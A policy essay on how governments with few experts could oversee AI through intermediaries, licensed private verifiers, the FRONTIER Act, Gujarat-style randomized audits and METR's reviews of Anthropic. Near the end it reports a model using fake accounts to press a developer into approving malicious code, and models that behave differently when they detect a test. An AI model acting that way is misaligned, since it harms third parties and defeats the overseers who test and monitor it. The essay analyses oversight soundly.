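Public buyers and payment firms are probably the best place for a government with few staff to start, because the state already controls its own purchases and payment firms usually need a licence from the central bank.

The danger is that a cautious intermediary will block too much. A government that wants to be sure might set the store's fine at $30 million. If the store thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that an app is illegal, its expected loss from carrying the app is

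0.02 × 0.1 × $30 million = $60,000

which is more than its commission. It will drop an app that is 98 per cent likely to be lawful, and the developer may have nobody to appeal to. A government can limit this by penalizing the store only if it ignores an official notice. But then officials have to find the illegal apps themselves, which uses up some of the time they had saved.

### Models that anyone can download

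All these techniques work only if there is a company to inspect, warn or cut off. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), it cannot recall them, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of the model, retrain it to remove its safeguards and pass it on.

Open-weight models are now close to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match the scores of the best closed models. On 3 December 2026 the leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in early 2026 on its own index. Both measure general ability, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

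A regulator that makes a closed model safer may therefore have only about three months before people can download one of similar ability. It can use that time to warn hospitals and banks or to fix vulnerable software. But it would struggle to finish a contested case that quickly, and a ruling against the closed model's developer would not affect the downloadable one. A government that wants to stop the downloadable model's weights from spreading has to act before the developer publishes them, and few governments have influence over a developer in Beijing.

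Intermediaries still matter for the largest of these models. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 3,000 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of 30 chips with 100 gigabytes each. Hardly anyone has that many chips at home, so most people who use the model will rent chips from a company or pay one to run the model for them. A regulator can impose duties on those companies if they are within its reach.

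This advantage may not last. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts the number of chips to 15, though it usually reduces quality somewhat. If better methods also halved the model size needed for a given ability each year, two chips would be enough after three years. Training with less compute also weakens the cloud provider's role, because smaller runs can fall below a reporting threshold and are easier to move to a provider that doesn't report.

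Downloadable models make less difference to rules on how organizations use AI. If a hospital runs Kimi on its own computers, inspectors can still visit it, the health ministry can withhold its funding, and it can lose its licence. A conversation or a fine will not stop someone who runs a model in private to plan an attack, and that person has no licence to revoke. The state has to watch for something else the plan requires, such as laboratory supplies, which is a job for the police and customs officers more than for an AI regulator.

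## Licensed private verifiers

A government with too few inspectors can require companies to hire private ones. The most developed plan of this kind for AI dates from December 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out the current version, in which the government decides what results it wants, licenses competing private regulators to achieve them, and requires companies to hire one. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to hire a regulator under this plan.

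### Results from the government, methods from the market

Self-driving cars are the simplest case. The government sets a maximum accident rate, and firms that want to act as regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods can meet it. One firm might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving, while another might write rules and send inspectors. Each carmaker signs a contract with a licensed regulator of its choice, which can impose requirements and collect fines with the government's authorization.

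The government tracks accidents among each private regulator's clients. If one regulator's clients crash too often, it can suspend or revoke that regulator's licence.

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, carmakers can switch between licensed regulators. To keep carmakers from choosing the most lenient one, every regulator has to achieve the same results, so regulators compete only on cost and efficiency. If one charges $10 million a year and another achieves the same accident rate for $6 million, the cheaper one should get the business. But a government that cannot measure the accident rate cannot tell whether the cheaper regulator has better technology or just does less work.

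Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier models is biological weapons. The government would require every developer to have a contract, by a set date, with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. There is no accident rate to measure, so a panel of experts would license companies whose testing justified "high confidence" that terrorists could not get useful help from the model. The panel would decide what counts as high confidence and could add specific measurements as the science improved.

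Private regulators could also work in many countries at once, which would help governments with few officials. Suppose seven private regulators check whether facial recognition systems treat demographic groups equally. One country licenses all seven, a second rejects the one that uses juries of ordinary people, and a third rejects the three that examine only training data. A company that hires a regulator licensed in all three countries can sell in all three. Each government still sets its own targets, and a poor country benefits from methods developed for a richer market.

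### Two deficits

Hadfield and Clark's plan is meant to solve two problems. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that legislatures and agencies can't turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but doesn't specify how to measure those risks or how much risk is acceptable. Most governments hope standards bodies will supply the details. The international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has companies adopt objectives such as fairness and document how they pursue them, but lets each company decide what the objectives mean in practice.

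The second problem, the democratic deficit, arises when private bodies do supply the details. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private organization, produced safety standards for the steam boilers that sometimes exploded on riverboats. Everyone wanted safe boilers, so it hardly mattered that the engineers were unelected. People disagree much more about what counts as bias in hiring software, and courts and legislatures normally settle such questions. But the committees that write AI standards consist mostly of engineers from the companies that will use the standards, and the public has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents.

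In a regulatory market, elected governments choose the results and private firms choose how to achieve them. This works well for car accidents but less well for biological weapons, because a panel that decides what "high confidence" means is also deciding how much risk the public should bear.

The technical deficit may also be smaller than Hadfield and Clark suggest. They describe how a Chinese standards body turned the country's 2023 rules on generative AI into numerical tests by 2024, so at least one government has written concrete requirements quickly. A model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. Nobody knows yet how these limits affect the quality or cost of Chinese models, and a model could pass the tests but still fail on a crucial question.

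### One developer under the FRONTIER Act

A bill in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would put part of the plan into law by creating licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill comes from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

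The bill was still far from becoming law in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it on 9 September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 17 September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

The bill has three tiers, and each adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Which developers it covers | Main duties it adds |
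|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past three years | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
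| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in the past three years | Hire an IVO for continuous assessment |

The new official in charge, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though some of the most capable models already fall below it.

Suppose a developer has earned $30 billion and spent $40 billion on AI over the past three years. That puts it in the top tier, so it needs both an annual audit and an IVO. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, while the IVO checks whether the framework is good enough. If the developer promised only a week of testing, it could pass the audit by testing for a week, as long as that met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, but the IVO would have to ask whether a week was enough.

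The developer must give the IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Suppose it reports on 1 March that the safeguards against weapons requests are weak:

- By 15 March the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the problem.
- By 22 March the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is adequate.
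- By 31 March the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

On 10 May the IVO concludes that a new version of the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. The IVO has 72 hours, until 13 May, to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

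The Secretary can then issue a provisional order that suspends the model, including its use inside the company. If the Secretary serves the order on 14 May, it takes effect that day and lasts until 28 June at the latest. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. The developer can challenge the final order in court. Until the final order is issued, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional claims. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on these grounds by another route.

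Breaking an emergency order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison. For most other violations, the maximum fine is $1 million a day. In the first section's example, it took a $2 billion penalty to deter the developer that skipped safety tests. A single violation would have to last 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to reach that amount. If an IVO inside the company raised the chance of detection from 50 to 90 per cent, the chance of paying would rise from 10 to 18 per cent (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4), but the violation would still have to last about three years for the fines to deter the developer. Fines for several violations at once would add up faster. A court could also order the developer to comply, which would probably worry a company of this size more than the fines.

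The bill lists fines for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or not filing reports, but no specific fine for rejecting an IVO's advice. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. An IVO would therefore be weaker than the private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's plan, which could impose requirements themselves.

The first IVO report might also be years away. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. There is no deadline for granting the first licence, but if that took another six months, the developer would have until the end of 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first report could arrive as late as mid-2029. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin.

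Congress would at least find out whether this was happening. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were of the AI industry.

### Two versions without a licence

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence, so the draft omits a central part of the plan Clark helped to write. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

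Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act set the same thresholds for deaths and damage, but only the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend a model while the evidence is in dispute and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use until a judge is convinced. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from a Secretary who invents a danger to punish them, but a model that is helping someone build a weapon can do a lot of harm while lawyers prepare their case.

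The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. They agreed to set up internal safety controls and a team to check them, appoint an independent external auditor, and create a board committee to receive the auditor's reports. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

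In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract. The commitment on board review is weaker still, since the White House said only that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

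| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the largest developers | IVOs with a government licence | Evaluators without a licence | Auditors the companies choose |
| How the government could stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce orders it, and a court can review the final order | It has to convince a court first | The accord gives it no power to do so |
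| Legal force | None unless Congress passes it | None, as a draft | None, as a voluntary promise |

The accord's advantage is that its auditors should be in place about three months after the signing, while the first IVO report might take two and a half years. The auditors could also gain experience that a later licensing scheme would need. The FRONTIER Act uses unlicensed auditors for the annual audit, which makes sense because it is easier to check whether a company kept a promise than whether the promise was adequate. A licence gives the government some control over who judges adequacy and a way to remove those who judge it badly.

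### What the state still has to do

A government that licenses verifiers still has to say what result it wants. In a regulatory market this is the democratic part of the work, but the House of Representatives bill leaves much of it open. It asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $100 billion. If p is the probability of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, the model is acceptable when

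p × $10 trillion < $100 billion

so p has to be below 1 per cent. A verifier who puts the cost of the catastrophe at $1 trillion would accept anything below 10 per cent. Both could claim to be applying the law. Unless the Under Secretary's rules settle such questions, a private firm will decide how large a risk the public has to accept.

The state also has to judge the verifiers. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find every element of an applicant's plan adequate, including its tests and how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary must also revoke a licence if new technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete. Both tasks require staff who understand the latest models and testing methods. The only fee in the bill pays for registering developers, so Congress would have to fund the supervision of verifiers.

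Revoking a licence could be difficult in a small market. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a cosponsor as saying that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". Suppose there are six companies and three verifiers, each with two clients. If the Under Secretary revokes one verifier's licence, the other two must immediately take on 50 per cent more work, or two of the world's largest AI developers will have nobody checking them. An official facing that choice may prefer to warn the bad verifier again.

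The threat of losing the licence matters more because almost nobody could sue a verifier. The bill would make IVOs immune from claims over a catastrophe, except when someone can prove by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. Without this immunity, a small firm could not survive a claim for billions of dollars and might refuse the work. But Hadfield and Clark point out that the credit rating agencies, whose failures contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, were also shielded from liability for their errors. No government formally oversaw them either. The bill would provide oversight of verifiers, but they would have good reason to be careful only if the government took overseeing them seriously.

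Finally, a referral helps only if the Secretary acts on it. The IVO has 72 hours to send one, but the Secretary has no deadline for responding and can decide to do nothing. If verifiers spotted and reported 80 per cent of imminent dangers and the Secretary acted on half of those reports, the government would stop only 40 per cent of the dangers. Better verifiers could raise that to 50 per cent at most.

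### Can a weak government regulate the regulators?

The obvious objection is that a government unable to regulate AI companies will be no better at regulating the firms that inspect them. It would need much the same experts for either job, and the verifiers have a motive to help their clients cheat. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would need more technical staff and proper funding, and that their plan can't supply the political will to regulate. They cite the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The American aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes that the regulator's oversight was inadequate.

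Proponents argue that private regulators would make the government's job smaller. A government might oversee five or ten of them instead of 1,000 companies. It would judge them by results, so it would not need to master all their methods. The regulators would supply data about the industry, and each would have an incentive to expose rivals that cheated.

The size of the saving depends on how many companies each verifier oversees. If there are n companies and m verifiers, supervising the verifiers is cheaper as long as

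cost of overseeing one verifier < (n / m) × cost of overseeing one company

With 1,000 companies and ten verifiers, there are 100 companies per verifier, so the government saves money even if overseeing a verifier takes 50 times as much work as overseeing a company. With six frontier developers and three verifiers, there are only two developers per verifier. The saving could then easily disappear, because judging whether a verifier's biological tests are sound takes much of the knowledge needed to run them. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge a related problem, that two or three developers are too few to support real competition between regulators.

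Even without that saving, the plan would help a government that can't raise enough tax, because companies pay for most of the work. Private firms can also offer salaries that a ministry can't. Hadfield and Clark mainly argue that a guaranteed market would attract investment in new ways of testing and controlling AI. Something similar happened in finance after 2008, when new reporting rules created demand for compliance software and private firms supplied it. But those tools mostly automated rules that governments had already written. Working out what makes a frontier model safe is much harder, and a guaranteed market doesn't ensure that anyone will do it.

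A regulatory market also does little to help a government whose authority is in dispute. A company like Clearview AI, which already ignores European fines, has no reason to pay a European verifier.

### When results take years to appear

Judging verifiers by results works well when harm is common and easy to count. Suppose cars should have no more than one accident per million kilometres, and each verifier's clients drive 400 million kilometres a year. A careful verifier's clients will have 400 accidents a year, plus or minus about 20 by chance. If a lax verifier's clients have 500, the government will notice within a year from accident records alone.

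The same method fails for catastrophes. Suppose a developer under a careful verifier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year, and a developer under a lax verifier has a 1 in 100 chance. Each verifier has two clients, which makes 20 developer-years over a decade. The chances of a clean record are

careful: 0.999^20 = 98 per cent

lax: 0.99^20 = 82 per cent

The lax verifier allows ten times the risk that the careful one does, but will still probably finish the decade with a perfect record. If the government initially thought a verifier was equally likely to be lax or careful, ten clean years should lower its estimate of the chance that the verifier is lax only from 50 to 45 per cent. By then the developers will have replaced their models many times.

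For such harms, the government has to judge the verifier's methods, the expert work that judging by results was meant to avoid. It could reduce the expertise needed by running its own tests. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments attack systems themselves to test a private regulator's procedures. A government could also hide 20 known weaknesses in a test model and count how many each licence applicant finds. If the pass mark is 16, an applicant that finds 90 per cent of weaknesses on average will pass 96 per cent of the time, and one that finds 60 per cent will pass 5 per cent of the time. A small team could run this exam, and several countries could share it.

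The exam can test only for the kinds of weakness officials already know about, and an applicant may work harder on it than on its ordinary assessments. The exam also shows only whether a verifier can find a weakness, and the verifier might still keep quiet about one it found in a paying client's model.

A government with few experts would therefore do best to start with uses of AI whose results it can measure. It could license firms to check chest X-ray tools, for example, and compare their verdicts with confirmed diagnoses a few months later. For catastrophic risks, it would have to rely on verifiers licensed elsewhere. If the FRONTIER Act became law, another country could require developers to have an American-licensed verifier, which would cost them almost nothing extra. But the bill gives foreign regulators no right to the full reports, so they would see only the redacted version that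 the developer publishes and would have to trust the American government to supervise the verifier properly.

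## Keeping paid auditors honest

A verifier that finds a dangerous weakness in a client's model has a reason to keep quiet, because the client pays its fees and can hire another verifier next year. Accountants and credit rating agencies face the same conflict of interest.

Suppose an honest report would cost the auditor a client worth V in future profits. If d is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and L is what the auditor would then lose, honesty pays when

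d × L ≥ V

If a client is worth $10 million to an auditor and a false report has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, the auditor must stand to lose at least $200 million from exposure to be deterred. A small testing company may not be worth that much, in which case no fine could make up for such a low chance of exposure. A government can raise that chance by checking auditors' work, and it can reduce the client's value to the auditor by not letting the client choose who audits it. Economists working with Gujarat's Pollution Control Board tried both at once.

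### The Gujarat audit experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays a private firm, whose team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples air and water, and reports to the Board. The rules looked strict because a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

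Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples. The Board barely read the reports, and the industry sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits because the Board did nothing with them.

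The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The old system continued at 240 of them, and a randomly selected 233 came under a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
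- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when or where they would happen.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

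and averaged the gaps. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

At a 20 per cent back-check rate, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them checked. Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors there were not expecting these checks, and the results did not affect their pay.

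| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot readings just below the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it) | 73 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Back-check soot readings in the same range | 19 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Readings for all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors do not seem to explain the drop.

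Under the old system, 44 per cent of the back-check readings were above the limit, but only about 16 per cent of the auditors' readings were. If auditors never invented a violation, they were reporting roughly a third of the real ones. By the same calculation, they reported more than four fifths under the new system. If the rest of enforcement stayed the same, a penalty less than half as large would then be enough to deter a plant.

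About six months after the last audits, the new system had lowered plants' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the Board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the Board had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

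That record probably mattered a great deal, because an honest report to a regulator that never acts gives a plant no reason to clean up. But the contrast with the extra inspections in the same state, which did not measurably reduce pollution, may be smaller than it looks. A preliminary analysis in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) put the effect of those inspections at about 0.1 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

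The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Some evidence from outside the randomized comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee does little if the plant can add a bribe, and back-checks are weak if a reputation for leniency still brings an auditor clients.

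Two other limits matter for anyone copying the design. About 30 per cent of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the new system did not significantly change that. The researchers also drew the auditors' names and raised the money themselves, whereas a corrupt agency could rig the draw or warn auditors about back-checks. The experiment can't show how often that would happen.

The scheme was at least cheap. Fees for the roughly 160 audits submitted under the new system each year came to about $150,000, and the back-checks cost extra.

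### Eight announced visits to an implant factory

Auditors in Gujarat were making up numbers. An auditor can also fail by never looking in the right place, as happened with the breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Surgeons around the world put them into several hundred thousand women. PIP had filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design.

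European law at the time required the manufacturer, PIP, to get a certificate from a "notified body", a private organization designated by a member state. No government agency had to approve the implants. PIP could choose and pay any suitable notified body in the EU, and in 1997 it hired the German company TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV Rheinland had to assess PIP's quality system, examine the design of the implants and visit periodically to check that the company was following the approved system. The law allowed it to make surprise visits and test products, but did not expressly require either. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. In that period it never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the auditors arrived. French inspectors found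 the gel in March 2010, after doctors reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV could have seen from PIP's delivery notes and invoices that the company was not buying enough of the approved gel. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. It had to take all necessary steps only when there was evidence that a device might not comply. Whether patients could claim damages would depend on national law.

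The German Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim, because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland cause for suspicion. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. A French commercial court in Toulon ruled against TÜV Rheinland in 2013, an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, and France's highest civil court quashed the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

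Under the European ruling, a certifier has to investigate if it sees signs of fraud, but one that never checks its client's invoices is unlikely to see any. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too, and the fraud doesn't prove that TÜV was lenient with a paying client. But a client is unlikely to reward an auditor for checking more than the law requires.

The EU has since tightened the rules. Notified bodies must make a surprise visit at least once every five years and test samples. For the riskiest devices they must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material bought matches the number of devices made. That check would probably have exposed PIP. Manufacturers still choose and pay the notified body.

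### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models are some of the most detailed published audits of a frontier developer. METR reached a similar verdict each time.

| Review published | What METR had | Its view of the risk | What it could not confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The February risk report and some non-public material | Very low | That Anthropic's evidence supported this conclusion |
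| 20 October 2026 | The internal version of the August report | Probably low | That Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk |
| 5 November 2026 | The private August report, internal data and interviews | Low for the models of mid-July | That Anthropic had been below its early-warning threshold |

The May review shows why an outsider should look at the underlying survey answers. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and considered the sample too small and the questions too crude to reveal much about the risk. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

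Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had less information in October. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report to assess the danger that a model might pursue aims its developer never intended. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it asked only for minor changes, mostly to wording.

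METR's access was much better for the November reviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can't check how the team weighed much of its best evidence, although METR lists the important items it could and could not discuss.

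Only an insider can compare the public and private versions of a company's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one difference that METR found. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. The public statement made the threshold look further away than the private figures did, though it was not false.

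Outside review can help even before the reviewers start. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling material for METR, the company came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed and that contained a fourth incident.

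SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says METR is not independent enough. METR has few staff, its access depends on Anthropic's consent, and some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts staff from AI laboratories. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to step aside.

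METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, apart from free use of its models, so the usual conflict over fees does not arise. But Anthropic still chose its reviewer. METR sharply criticized the evidence, which suggests it does not simply tell the company what it wants to hear. Its verdicts alone can't show whether it is lenient, because an honest reviewer of a low-risk company and a lenient reviewer of a riskier one would both report low risk. In Gujarat, the two kinds of auditor could be told apart only through the back-checks.

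In mid-October 2026, while METR was still working on the November assessment, Anthropic announced better terms for outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the principle that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic has given up its veto and can redact only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. These terms make it harder for Anthropic to hide an unwelcome finding, but it can still decide which evaluators to invite back.

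### Six developers and three auditors

In a scheme for frontier AI modelled on Gujarat's, a public body would choose the auditors. Suppose there are six developers and three auditing firms. Every two years, the body would assign two developers to each firm by lot. If each developer's annual audit costs $20 million and a back-check of the auditor's work costs $5 million, each developer would pay $25 million a year into a common fund, whatever the auditor finds.

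The small number of firms weakens the back-checks. If one audit in five is back-checked, an auditor with two clients who falsifies both reports has only a 36 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^2) of having at least one of them checked. To match the 89 per cent in the Gujarat example, the body would have to back-check about two thirds of all audits.

Checking part of every audit would work better. Suppose an auditor falsifies five of the 50 tests in an audit. A second team that repeats ten tests at random has a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one false result. If the auditor does the same for two clients and the team repeats ten tests from each audit, the chance rises to about 90 per cent.

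Drawing lots also works only if the firms are interchangeable. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and a specialist in biological risks could not simply swap places with a management consultancy. The body could draw separately for each part of the audit, but not for biological weapons testing if only one firm can do it. It would also need to stop auditors from taking jobs with a developer soon after auditing it, because an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of being rewarded with one.

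A country with few experts could run a version of this for the chest X-ray tools in its public hospitals. These tools have more sellers, and more people are able to test them. A university hospital could do the back-checks, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and the health ministry could stop buying any tool that failed. Honest audits would achieve little if the ministry kept buying failed tools.

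### What could replace the second measurement

A back-check in Gujarat was simple because two people who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. No instrument measures how dangerous a model is. Several methods could each do part of the job:

| Method | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second team repeats some of the tests on the same version of the model | Invented or altered results | Dangers that the tests don't cover |
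| A second team searches for weaknesses without seeing the auditor's list | An auditor who didn't look hard or kept quiet | Weaknesses that neither team knows how to find |
| Officials compare computing records with the training and testing the developer has declared | Undeclared models and tests that never took place | Tests that took place but were badly designed |
| A second team reads the same transcripts | Misleading descriptions of what the model did | The reasons for its behaviour |

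The body could pay the auditor a bonus for finding a high share of the weaknesses that the second team finds in its independent search. If the second team finds 20 weaknesses and the auditor found 15 of them, the auditor's share is 75 per cent.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses the model has. Biologists count fish in a lake in a similar way:

total ≈ (auditor's finds × second team's finds) / finds in common

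This gives an estimate of 30 × 20 / 15 = 40 weaknesses, of which the teams have together found 35. If only three were on both lists, the estimate would be 200, with 47 found, and the developer would have good reason to delay the release. The formula assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. In practice, both teams would find the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

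Computing records are the AI equivalent of PIP's silicone invoices. If a developer says it used a million chip-hours on safety tests, its data centre's logs should show them, and an unexplained month of heavy use could point to an undeclared model. The auditor would need the original logs, because the developer's summary could leave out the same things as its report.

Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have each published an investigation of the same behaviour by Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 test runs at the institute, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Both investigators found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's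 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were in a test.

Back-checks can't easily catch an AI model that behaves differently when it is tested. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming and could switch on their pollution controls for the day, but the second team, which did the back-check, arrived without warning. A model that recognizes tests will behave well for both the auditor and the second team, so their results will match and both will earn the bonus for accuracy.

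The closest thing to a surprise visit is probably a random sample of the model's ordinary work. Developers can search such records in bulk. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for signs of internet access, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. A back-checker should draw its own sample and have people or another company's model read it, so that Claude isn't the only reviewer of its own behaviour.

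## Liability and insurance in place of inspection

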